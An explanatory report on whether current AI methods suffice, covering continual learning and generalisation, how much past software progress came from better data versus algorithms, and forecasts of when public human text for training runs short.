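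Results from 2026 show that a longer memory can greatly improve a model's score without changing its parameters. In its official test on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and scored 7.8%. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the score rose to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's score likewise rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in OpenAI's own setup, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

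Patel doubts that such a memory could hold six months of work, because of the storage it would need. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for every token in its context window. An hour of video takes about a million tokens. Six months in an office is about 1,000 hours, so a recording of it would take about a billion tokens and need 320 terabytes for a single user. Newer designs need less, and written notes would be far more compact than video. But people don't keep a full record either. They compress what they learn, and Patel suspects that this compression is part of what makes their knowledge useful in other situations.

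Updating the parameters would avoid the storage problem but bring back the poor sample efficiency of training. Patel gives the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and keeps learning from which ones they accept. It can do so because it learns the same narrow task from more than 400 million requests a day, which is more than any single employer could supply.

Patel thinks researchers already have promising ideas. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of the model keeps an entire long session in its context window. The developer then trains a second copy, which has not seen the session, to make the same predictions. This moves the lessons of the session into the model's parameters and needs no outside score. Patel sketches how such a system might work by the end of 2027, so even a leading sceptic allows that the problem may be solved within a year or so. However, none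 of these methods has yet let a model learn a different job for each user.

### Generalisation

Sutskever illustrated poor generalisation with a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model fixes the second bug but brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on hard programming tests.

Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models resemble the first. He suspected that developers make the problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the published benchmarks, which raises scores faster than usefulness.

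Some evidence supports this suspicion. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller. In a puzzle built on common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this would be consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

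Software built around a model can be even narrower. The Decoder's report on the launch of ARC-AGI-3 describes a hand-made setup that scored 97.1% on a familiar environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 attempts by the two leading models. Both scored below 0.5%, and they sometimes dropped a correct idea or kept a wrong one.

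Models' failures in spring are a poor guide to what models could do by autumn. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier version of the test, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special setup. Targeted training may explain part of these results. Sutskever himself said in 2024 that models generalise to some degree, and that people keep raising the standard for what counts as generalisation. It is still unclear whether practice on tasks with clear answers improves performance on tasks without them. Researchers can test this directly by training models on one kind of task and measuring their performance on another.

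### A list of six problems

In November 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, made the broadest version of this argument, listing six unsolved research problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard argued that language models had made no progress on any of them and that, because nobody can predict when basic science will succeed, AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years.

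The claim of "no progress" was too strong, and as of 2026 it is untenable for at least three of the six problems. METR found that a model can finish tasks that take a person 27 hours, which requires dividing them into parts and keeping track of those parts. The results on ARC-AGI-3 show progress in generalisation and in learning from little experience within a session. Dreamer 4 learned a lot from 2,500 hours of video, only 100 of which came with a record of the player's keystrokes, but it is not a language model, so the claim does not strictly cover it.

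Bouchard's case is stronger on the other two. Models in use still don't keep learning the way an employee does. They have become more reliable, but METR's figure of 27 hours is for tasks that a model completes only half the time, and the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fails most of its projects. An employer who needs work to be right 99.9% of the time learns little from either measure.

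### Closing the gaps or covering them

None of this shows that the gaps will keep AI out of office work, and Patel does not claim that they will. A company trains a model once and then runs it in billions of sessions, so it can use data very inefficiently and still make a profit. Reading every public code repository makes sense for a program that can then take on thousands of jobs at once, though it would be absurd preparation for a student's first job. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that jobs could disappear quickly even if models always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. People would keep the work that costs more to automate than it pays in wages and that changes faster than developers can retrain their models.

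The two sides therefore largely agree about common tasks that a model can practise repeatedly, but disagree about tasks for which experience is scarce. Patel points out that a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task, each in an identical copy of the code. They can't run the same election campaign or court case a thousand times, and each real attempt may take months or years. Much of what an employee learns is also specific to one company, such as who has to approve what and which of its systems tend to fail.

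A person who needs ten examples to master a problem that comes up once a week at work will take ten weeks. A model that needs a thousand will take 19 years, and more money can't shorten that unless a developer can simulate the problem or collect examples from many employers at once. Those who think current methods suffice expect that developers usually can, or that a model with enough varied practice will need only a few examples and a good set of notes. Their critics expect that in much of the economy neither will work until someone finds a better way for models to learn. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether practice on repeatable tasks will carry over to such problems. If it does, developers can make up for the gaps in current methods with more data, at a cost that wages would justify. Otherwise, they will have to close those gaps first.

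## How much past progress came from better data

Supporters and critics of current methods both expect more data to make models more capable. Morris credited every past breakthrough to a new source of data, but he argued from history and did not measure how much data contributed. Measurements would help because forecasters usually extend past trends, such as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If most of that fall came from better data, it will continue only while developers keep finding better data. A data shortage would slow it less if most of it came from better algorithms.

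### How researchers measure software progress

Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute. If a developer needed 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score last year and needs a third of that now, software progress was 3x in a year.

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or a set of newspaper articles. They then fitted the scaling law with one change, replacing the real amount of data D with an "effective" amount that grows each year:

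D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year and b is the rate of growth. With b = 0.35, for example, one token in 2023 would be worth two in 2021. They treated parameter count the same way and combined the two rates into one for compute.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8x a year, which people usually round to 3x. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had.

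The estimate is very uncertain. In a 2026 review for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, calculated from updated data. Over six years, the low end compounds to 11x and the high end to about 70 billion. Ho also describes Parker Whitfill's argument that the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times too high because the method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one time. In fact, some have better algorithms and data than others.

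The formula also has no term for data quality. If a developer replaces a poor dataset with a good one of the same size, the model improves although N and D have not changed, so the gain appears in the fit as an effect of the passage of time. Ho and colleagues knew this and listed better data among the algorithmic improvements. But the result is usually called "algorithmic progress", which suggests new network designs and training procedures.

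### Millidge's case for data

In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that much of what they called algorithmic progress was really progress in data. His main example compared Qwen3, a model that Alibaba released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He said the two had practically identical designs and training setups, yet Qwen3 was vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, written to teach the skills that developers test.

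Millidge compared this to an exam taken by two equally gifted children, one of whom has had years of coaching. The coached child does far better, but mainly on that kind of exam. Millidge expected Llama 2 to be better than Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests. So some of what he calls data progress is a change in what models are good at. That is still progress for a customer who wants help with mathematics, but not every skill will improve equally.

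The example also doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. As Millidge acknowledged, Qwen3's dataset was bigger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. His other evidence was that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion. That shows how much AI companies valued data, though they spent far more on compute.

Millidge said he was arguing from experience in the field, without detailed evidence. To check his view, he proposed taking a model design from 2022 and one from 2025, training each separately on 2022 data and 2025 data with the same compute, and seeing whether the change in design or data made more difference. He expected it to be the data.

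### The experiment by Patel and Han

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (a network design and its training settings) and one public dataset. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, selected from a crawl of the whole web by a filter trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

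They trained models at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, trying several model sizes at each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They could not compare how well the models predicted text, because each model would have an advantage on text like its own training data.

Patel and Han expressed the gains as compute multipliers. To get the multiplier for a new dataset:

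1. Plot the scores of models trained on the old dataset against the compute used to train them, and do the same for the new dataset.
2. Read off the old dataset's score at a chosen budget, such as 10^19 FLOP.
3. Find the smallest budget at which the new dataset reaches that score.
4. Divide the first budget by the second.

Training on the 2025 data matched the 2019 score with about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP instead of 10^19, a compute multiplier of 12.0. Changing the recipe instead gave a multiplier of 3.7. On these figures, the multiplier from better data was over three times as large as the one from better models.

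When Patel and Han measured the two changes together, they got 1.57x a year, which compounds to only about 15x. They described the two gains as mostly independent, but if that were so, a developer who adopted both should need about 44 times less compute (12.0 × 3.7).

| Change between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset only | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| New model recipe only | 1.24x | 3.7x |
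| Both, if the gains multiplied | 1.87x | 44x |
| Both, as measured | 1.57x | about 15x |

Their error bars do not explain the difference. The top of their range for the joint gain, one standard deviation above the estimate, is 1.65x a year, or 20x over the six years.

Their evidence for independence came from a grid of all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They gave each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points, and adding the two explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That can hold across the whole grid even if the newest recipe adds little to the newest dataset. Forecasts also depend on savings in compute rather than points on a test, and the compute multipliers overlap heavily.

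Because the gains overlap, how much of the total is credited to data depends on which change comes first. Changing the dataset first would save 12x, and the new recipe would then add only about 1.25x. Changing the recipe first would save 3.7x, and the new dataset would then add about 4x. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more in the second. The ratio of more than three to one holds only when each change is measured alone.

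### Small models and easy tests

The models in this experiment were tiny. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten million times as much compute. Even the smallest dataset had more than 6 billion tokens, so the experiment measured the value of better text but could not measure the value of more text.

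How good a dataset looks also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which combines 22 sources, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspected that the Pile's scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary debates did little to help models answer multiple-choice questions about ordinary English text. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a test of legal knowledge.

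Most of the datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, which developers now use heavily. Patel and Han pointed out that the stock of pages is finite, which limits how much developers can gain from better selection.

Selection may also matter less for big models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, provided they made enough passes over it. Large models can apparently learn something even from bad pages, and filtering leaves them with less data. The paper projects that for a crawl of 240 trillion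 tokens, not filtering could become the best choice from about 10^30 FLOP. That is ten thousand times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so filtering should still help today, though perhaps by less than 12x.

Patel and Han's method may also underestimate the value of model research. They argued that this research mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. As developers add parameters and chips, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research has gone into preventing this. A multiplier measured on models that never had these problems doesn't count that work.

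### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the algorithms responsible for the total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023 that the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most reduced compute by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected if the gains had multiplied, a shortfall similar to the one in Patel and Han's results.

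They found most of the missing gain in changes that save more compute as models get bigger. The most important was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a gain of 352x. Another 3.7x came from following Hoffmann and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, and 2.6x came from everything else. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

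If developers had switched to transformers in 2017 and then invented nothing else, they would still have measured more progress over the LSTM each year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how large this effect could be, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain was 21,400x with the actual growth in compute, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP.

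The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Ho notes in his review that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budgets. The paper cautions that the result is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's trend.

Gundlach and colleagues' study barely overlaps with Patel and Han's, so their findings conflict less than they may seem to. The biggest change Gundlach and colleagues found was the switch to transformers, which was complete before Patel and Han's comparison began with GPT-2. Patel and Han also gave every recipe the best split between parameters and tokens, which removes the second biggest change. Their 3.7x therefore covers only the smaller, later improvements. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets.

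Some readers nevertheless concluded from the paper that data had contributed at most threefold in eleven years. In the earlier version, the algorithms accounted for 6,930x of the 22,000x, which left a factor of about three. A co-author replied in an online discussion that the paper had neither claimed this nor shown that data filled the gap. The co-author added that the paper was explaining prediction error, whereas better data may matter more for performance on tasks. The revised version leaves a gap of 6.5x, which doubles the supposed limit on data, although the revision added no new evidence about data.

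For datasets, Gundlach and colleagues relied on earlier research, citing a 2024 study that reported a 10x gain for its own dataset, DCLM, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Those tests used 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times more than Patel and Han's largest budget. A 10x gain at that scale suggests that the benefit of careful selection does not fade quickly as compute grows.

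### Putting the pieces together

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tried to account for all kinds of improvement at once. He guessed that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, had cut the compute needed for training by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counted data separately and thought it important, but said he could not put an overall number on it.

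Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that 6x came from cheaper hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the hardware and 8x from data. Nanochat learned from selected educational pages, while GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit. He chose the four factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. Someone could test it by training nanochat on GPT-2's data.

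In his review for Epoch AI, Ho concluded that software progress was probably faster than his 2024 paper had estimated, and that less of it came from algorithms. His best guess was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Ho thought the two models' designs were too similar for new algorithms to explain a gain that large. He credited both better data and algorithms that help more at large scale, and doubted that either could explain the whole gain.

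Part of his case for data was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation makes software progress look very fast because researchers usually count only the compute for the new model, not for its teacher. It lets a developer reach a known level of ability with little compute, but someone has to build a model at that level first.

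Ho also pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this, unlike algorithms that need scale. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. He did not think either explanation fully accounted for the numbers.

### Progress after pretraining

Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, but most of the recent progress came from elsewhere. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how well the company's pretrained models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training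 and from reasoning. Lorica (2026) gives a clear example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same prediction error after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 for overall capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Such a gain could reasonably be credited to either data or algorithms. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, because the developer spends compute to find good solutions and then trains the model on them, but one could equally call it a new algorithm. The tasks, the scoring and the training procedure all had to improve together, so the credit due to data depends partly on how one classifies these improvements. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also works better at larger scale, but knows of no study that has measured how its compute multiplier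 changes as models grow.

Pretraining then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It does not list data separately, although research could include work on datasets. Mowshowitz mentions, but doubts, a concern that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. If the speed-up is real, a shortage of data had probably not already stalled pretraining.

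### How quickly rivals catch up

Patel has also argued indirectly for the importance of data. In June 2026 he noted that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He reasoned that a company can obtain data by sending questions to a rival's model and training on the answers, but can't obtain the rival's training tricks or design details that way. If those secrets drove most of the progress, he said, catching up would be harder than it is.

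Open models are still not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Copying a leading model is also cheap. In *What I learned this week*, Patel supposed that a company would need a trillion tokens of the model's output to capture most of its ability, though he said he had no idea if this was right. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $25 million. Hiding the model's reasoning would not fully prevent copying, since a user can ask the model to write out its working.

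But easy copying shows only that data can transfer ability from one model to another, not that data created the ability in the first place. A model's answers reflect everything that went into making it, including its design and the compute spent on training. If a company with a better, secret algorithm sold access to its model, rivals could copy much of the resulting ability by training on its answers, without learning the algorithm.

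Rivals also improve by other means. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot says design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times more efficient to scale than Kimi K2. For comparison, Ho's best guess of 10x a year for software progress works out to about 1.8x in three months. Kimi K3 was also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought its size explained many of its gains. He was sure that Moonshot had trained it partly on Claude's outputs, but equally sure that this was far from the full explanation.

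The size of the gap also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. One would expect this if developers had chosen their training data to suit the public tests, whether they copied that data or made it themselves. The result supports Patel's view that data drives the catching up, but suggests that rivals catch up less than the headline figures imply.

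Recent restrictions don't cleanly test how much Chinese developers gained by copying American models, because their access to chips was restricted too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that American companies have made their models harder to copy and that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. Copying may have mattered a great deal, although several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. But the United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. A developer with plenty of chips but no access to its rivals' outputs would be a cleaner test.

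## How much human text there is and when it will be used up

Developers get most of their pretraining data from the public web. Better selection has brought them large gains, as Patel and Han's experiment showed, but it discards pages, and people write new ones slowly. The best-known forecast of when the text will run short comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published it in 2022 and revised it heavily in June 2024. In the revised forecast, the most likely year is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

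Any number of developers can train on the same page without using it up, so Sutskever's comparison of data to fossil fuel is misleading in this respect. Villalobos and colleagues count the stock as fully used when a single training run needs as many tokens as all usable public text can supply. A developer who then wants a bigger run has no new public text to add.

### Counting the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in. They picked 100 common and rare words, measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web pages, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The estimate also depends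 on the search tool, because Google's ordinary search page shows only about half as many results as the programming interface they used.

The amount of text then follows from a multiplication:

tokens = pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte

An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so 250 billion pages contain about 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It is probably higher because it comes from a simulation that drew each input from a range, and the ranges extend further toward more text than toward less.

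| Stock | Estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

Villalobos and colleagues used a separate method for the whole web. They used statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled this figure to the number of internet users in each earlier year and added up the yearly amounts. The total includes social media posts that no search engine can reach, so they treat it as an upper limit.

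The figures for images and video depend on how many tokens each is assumed to be worth. The paper counts one image as 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of three and the hundreds that image models use, and one second of video as one image. Its video figure also seems to be wrong. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, so ten years at 30 tokens a second would come to about 300 trillion tokens, but the paper gives 100 trillion. Scaling that 300 trillion up by YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic would give over 4,000 trillion tokens for all video. If only the speech is useful to a language model, at four or five tokens a second, the total drops to roughly 600 trillion. Nobody knows which rate is right, so video could add about as much as the indexed web holds, or several times more.

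The supply of text grows slowly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear as new ones arrive. Between 2% and 16% of links break each year, according to studies of dead links. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the indexed web grows by between 0% and 10% a year, so the forecast depends mostly on the demand for text, which has more than doubled every year.

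### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is spam, boilerplate or repetition, and training on it does little good. Villalobos and colleagues used two earlier experiments to estimate how much is worth keeping. In one, researchers made an excellent dataset from Common Crawl by filtering out about 30% of the text. In the other, the best results came from discarding half of a dataset that ordinary filtering had already cut to a fifth of its original size. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates.

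A model gains something from reading the same text several times, so they then multiplied the stock by up to five to account for repetition. The effective stock is the amount of text developers keep times this multiplier. If developers keep a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, they have about 100 trillion. The effective stock is then 300 trillion with a multiplier of three, or 400 trillion with a multiplier of four.

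Epoch AI's summary of its forecast puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the paper itself, demand overtakes supply at about 400 trillion. At the growth rate given below, the difference moves the date when this happens by only four months.

The figures in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offer a check on the quality adjustment. Reflection, an American start-up, collected 245 billion raw pages for its Beam model, about as many as the estimate for Google's whole index, although a lot of them were copies. It removed exact duplicates and set aside pages in other languages, which left 111 trillion tokens of English and technical text. The rest of the process went as follows:

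| After this step | Trillion tokens left |
|---|---|
| Removing exact duplicates | 111.0 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 52.7 |
| Filtering by simple rules, such as length | 19.5 |
| Filtering with models trained to judge quality | 9.7 |

Reflection therefore kept about 18% of the text that remained after deduplication, well within the range of 10% to 40%.

The same table suggests that the stock could be smaller than Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Their range is for deduplicated text, but they applied it to every page in Google's index. If the index contained as many near-duplicates as Reflection's crawl, removing them would shrink its 510 trillion tokens to about 240 trillion before any quality filtering, and the effective stock would be about half as large. Google leaves some duplicates out of its index, so the right correction is probably smaller.

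Reflection's other tests support the opposite conclusion. It sorted its English web text into 20 tiers of quality and tested how many to keep. The smallest test models did best on the top three tiers, and the largest on the top six. Reflection kept nine for the full model, which was much larger still. Mohri and colleagues also found that larger models gained from text that only hurt smaller ones. The usable share of the web should therefore rise as developers spend more compute.

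Better filters also keep good text that older ones discard. Reflection found that a standard set of filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the web text on mathematics, science and programming in its final dataset, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

### Working out the date

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. Training datasets had grown 2.4x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 3.0x. The largest ones at the time had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. Starting from 10 trillion in early 2024, the number of years t until a dataset reaches 400 trillion tokens is:

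10 × 2.4^t = 400, so t = ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 4.2

That gives 2028. Starting from 15 trillion tokens brings the date forward by about five months.

Datasets can't keep growing at that rate without enough compute to process them, so Villalobos and colleagues made a second projection from an earlier forecast of the largest training runs. They converted compute (C) into tokens (D) using the rule D = √(20C/6), and gave the two projections equal weight. The second closely follows the first until about 2030, after which its growth slows.

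According to the forecast, the training run that uses up the stock will take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. For that much compute, the rule gives √(20 × 5 × 10^28 / 6), or about 410 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the forecast's estimate of the stock. Such a run would train a model with about 20 trillion parameters.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption | Years from early 2024 | Date |
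|---|---|---|
| Stock of 400 trillion tokens, growth of 2.4x a year | 4.2 | 2028 |
| Stock twice as large | 5.0 | 2029 |
| Stock half as large | 3.4 | 2027 |
| Growth of 1.9x a year | 5.7 | about the end of 2029 |
| Growth of 3.0x a year | 3.4 | 2027 |
| Models overtrained by 5x | 3.3 | 2027 |
| Models overtrained by 100x | 1.6 | 2025 |

Because demand grows exponentially, doubling the stock of text delays the date it runs out by less than ten months, and a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. The large uncertainty about the size of the web therefore has a fairly small effect on that date.

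Overtraining can matter more. A model overtrained by 5x gets five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, which takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data for the same compute. Overtraining by 100x takes ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that chooses the most profitable size for its models, and found that anything from almost no overtraining to about 100x could make sense, depending on how much customers care about price. Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by about 10x.

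### What the forecasters concluded

News reports focused on when the text would run out. Fortune (2024) opened its story by claiming that AI systems "could soon run out of what keeps making them smarter". Later claims were stronger. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes and disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI training had already exhausted all human data.

Villalobos and colleagues were more hopeful. They thought developers could not keep relying on public human text for another decade, but would probably overcome the shortage with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training. They also estimated that developers could sustain progress for three to six years after the text ran out, at a falling rate, by training ever larger models on the same text. They cited Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who in 2023 estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data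 would stall the scaling of AI.

The forecast has been revised before, so its date should be treated with caution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It put the total at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that about half was web pages and half was curated material such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than curated collections, which raised the estimate to about five times its original size. Others showed that models could usefully read the same text more than once, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

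In two years, the estimated stock grew from 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, and the projected date for using it up moved from 2024 to 2028. These changes are consistent, since a thirtyfold increase lasts 3.9 years if use grows 2.4x a year. The estimate rose because researchers had learned to use text they previously thought worthless, not because people had written thirty times as much. Researchers may do so again, but another four-year delay would take another thirtyfold increase. The effective stock already counts most of the usable web and several passes over it, so those two sources can't supply that increase again.

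### Comparing the forecast with what happened

Epoch AI was still publishing the 2024 estimate in May 2026. If the largest datasets had kept growing 2.4x a year from 10 trillion tokens in early 2024, they would now have about 115 trillion.

The disclosed datasets are much smaller. Tramel, who keeps a tracker of open models, quotes developers' own totals up to February 2026. The reports on Beam and on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) add two later totals.

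| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | spring 2025 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 33 |
| Beam (Reflection) | November 2026 | 23.8 |

The largest token total in the table rose about 2.6x between July 2024 and April 2025, to 40 trillion, which was faster than forecast. No later model in the table has exceeded it. It is about a tenth of the forecast stock at the point where demand would overtake supply.

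Developers use less human text than even these totals suggest. According to Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, about half of Kimi K2.5's training tokens came from a second stage that mixed text with images. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a collection of 20 trillion. More than 8 trillion tokens in the collection were synthetic, so the model was trained on only about 10 trillion tokens of other text. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens include repetition, and Reflection had only 13.7 trillion unique tokens.

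The amount of text in a token also varies. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on another recent model, gives a total of 12.5 trillion tokens but estimates that other developers' software would have divided the same text into more than 15 trillion. A 20% difference between two models' token counts may therefore not reflect any difference in the amount of text.

Beam also shows that a developer can run short of the best text long before it runs out of usable text. Reflection chose to leave tens of trillions of tokens of English web pages unused and instead made an average of 2.3 passes over its code and 2.1 over its scientific and technical text. The shortage will probably develop gradually, as developers choose between repeating good pages and adding worse ones, rather than arrive in a single year when the text runs out.

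Epoch AI's database of notable models gives a very different growth rate for language datasets, 3.7x a year, but that average is a poor guide to the past two years. It includes years of much easier growth, because the database goes back to 2010, when researchers trained on a few million words. If datasets had kept growing at that rate, 10 trillion tokens in early 2024 would have become nearly 400 trillion by now, and the stock would already be fully used.

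### What secrecy hides

The companies with the most compute mostly keep their datasets secret, so the disclosed totals come largely from open models, whose developers usually have fewer chips. These totals could have stopped growing even if the largest private datasets kept growing.

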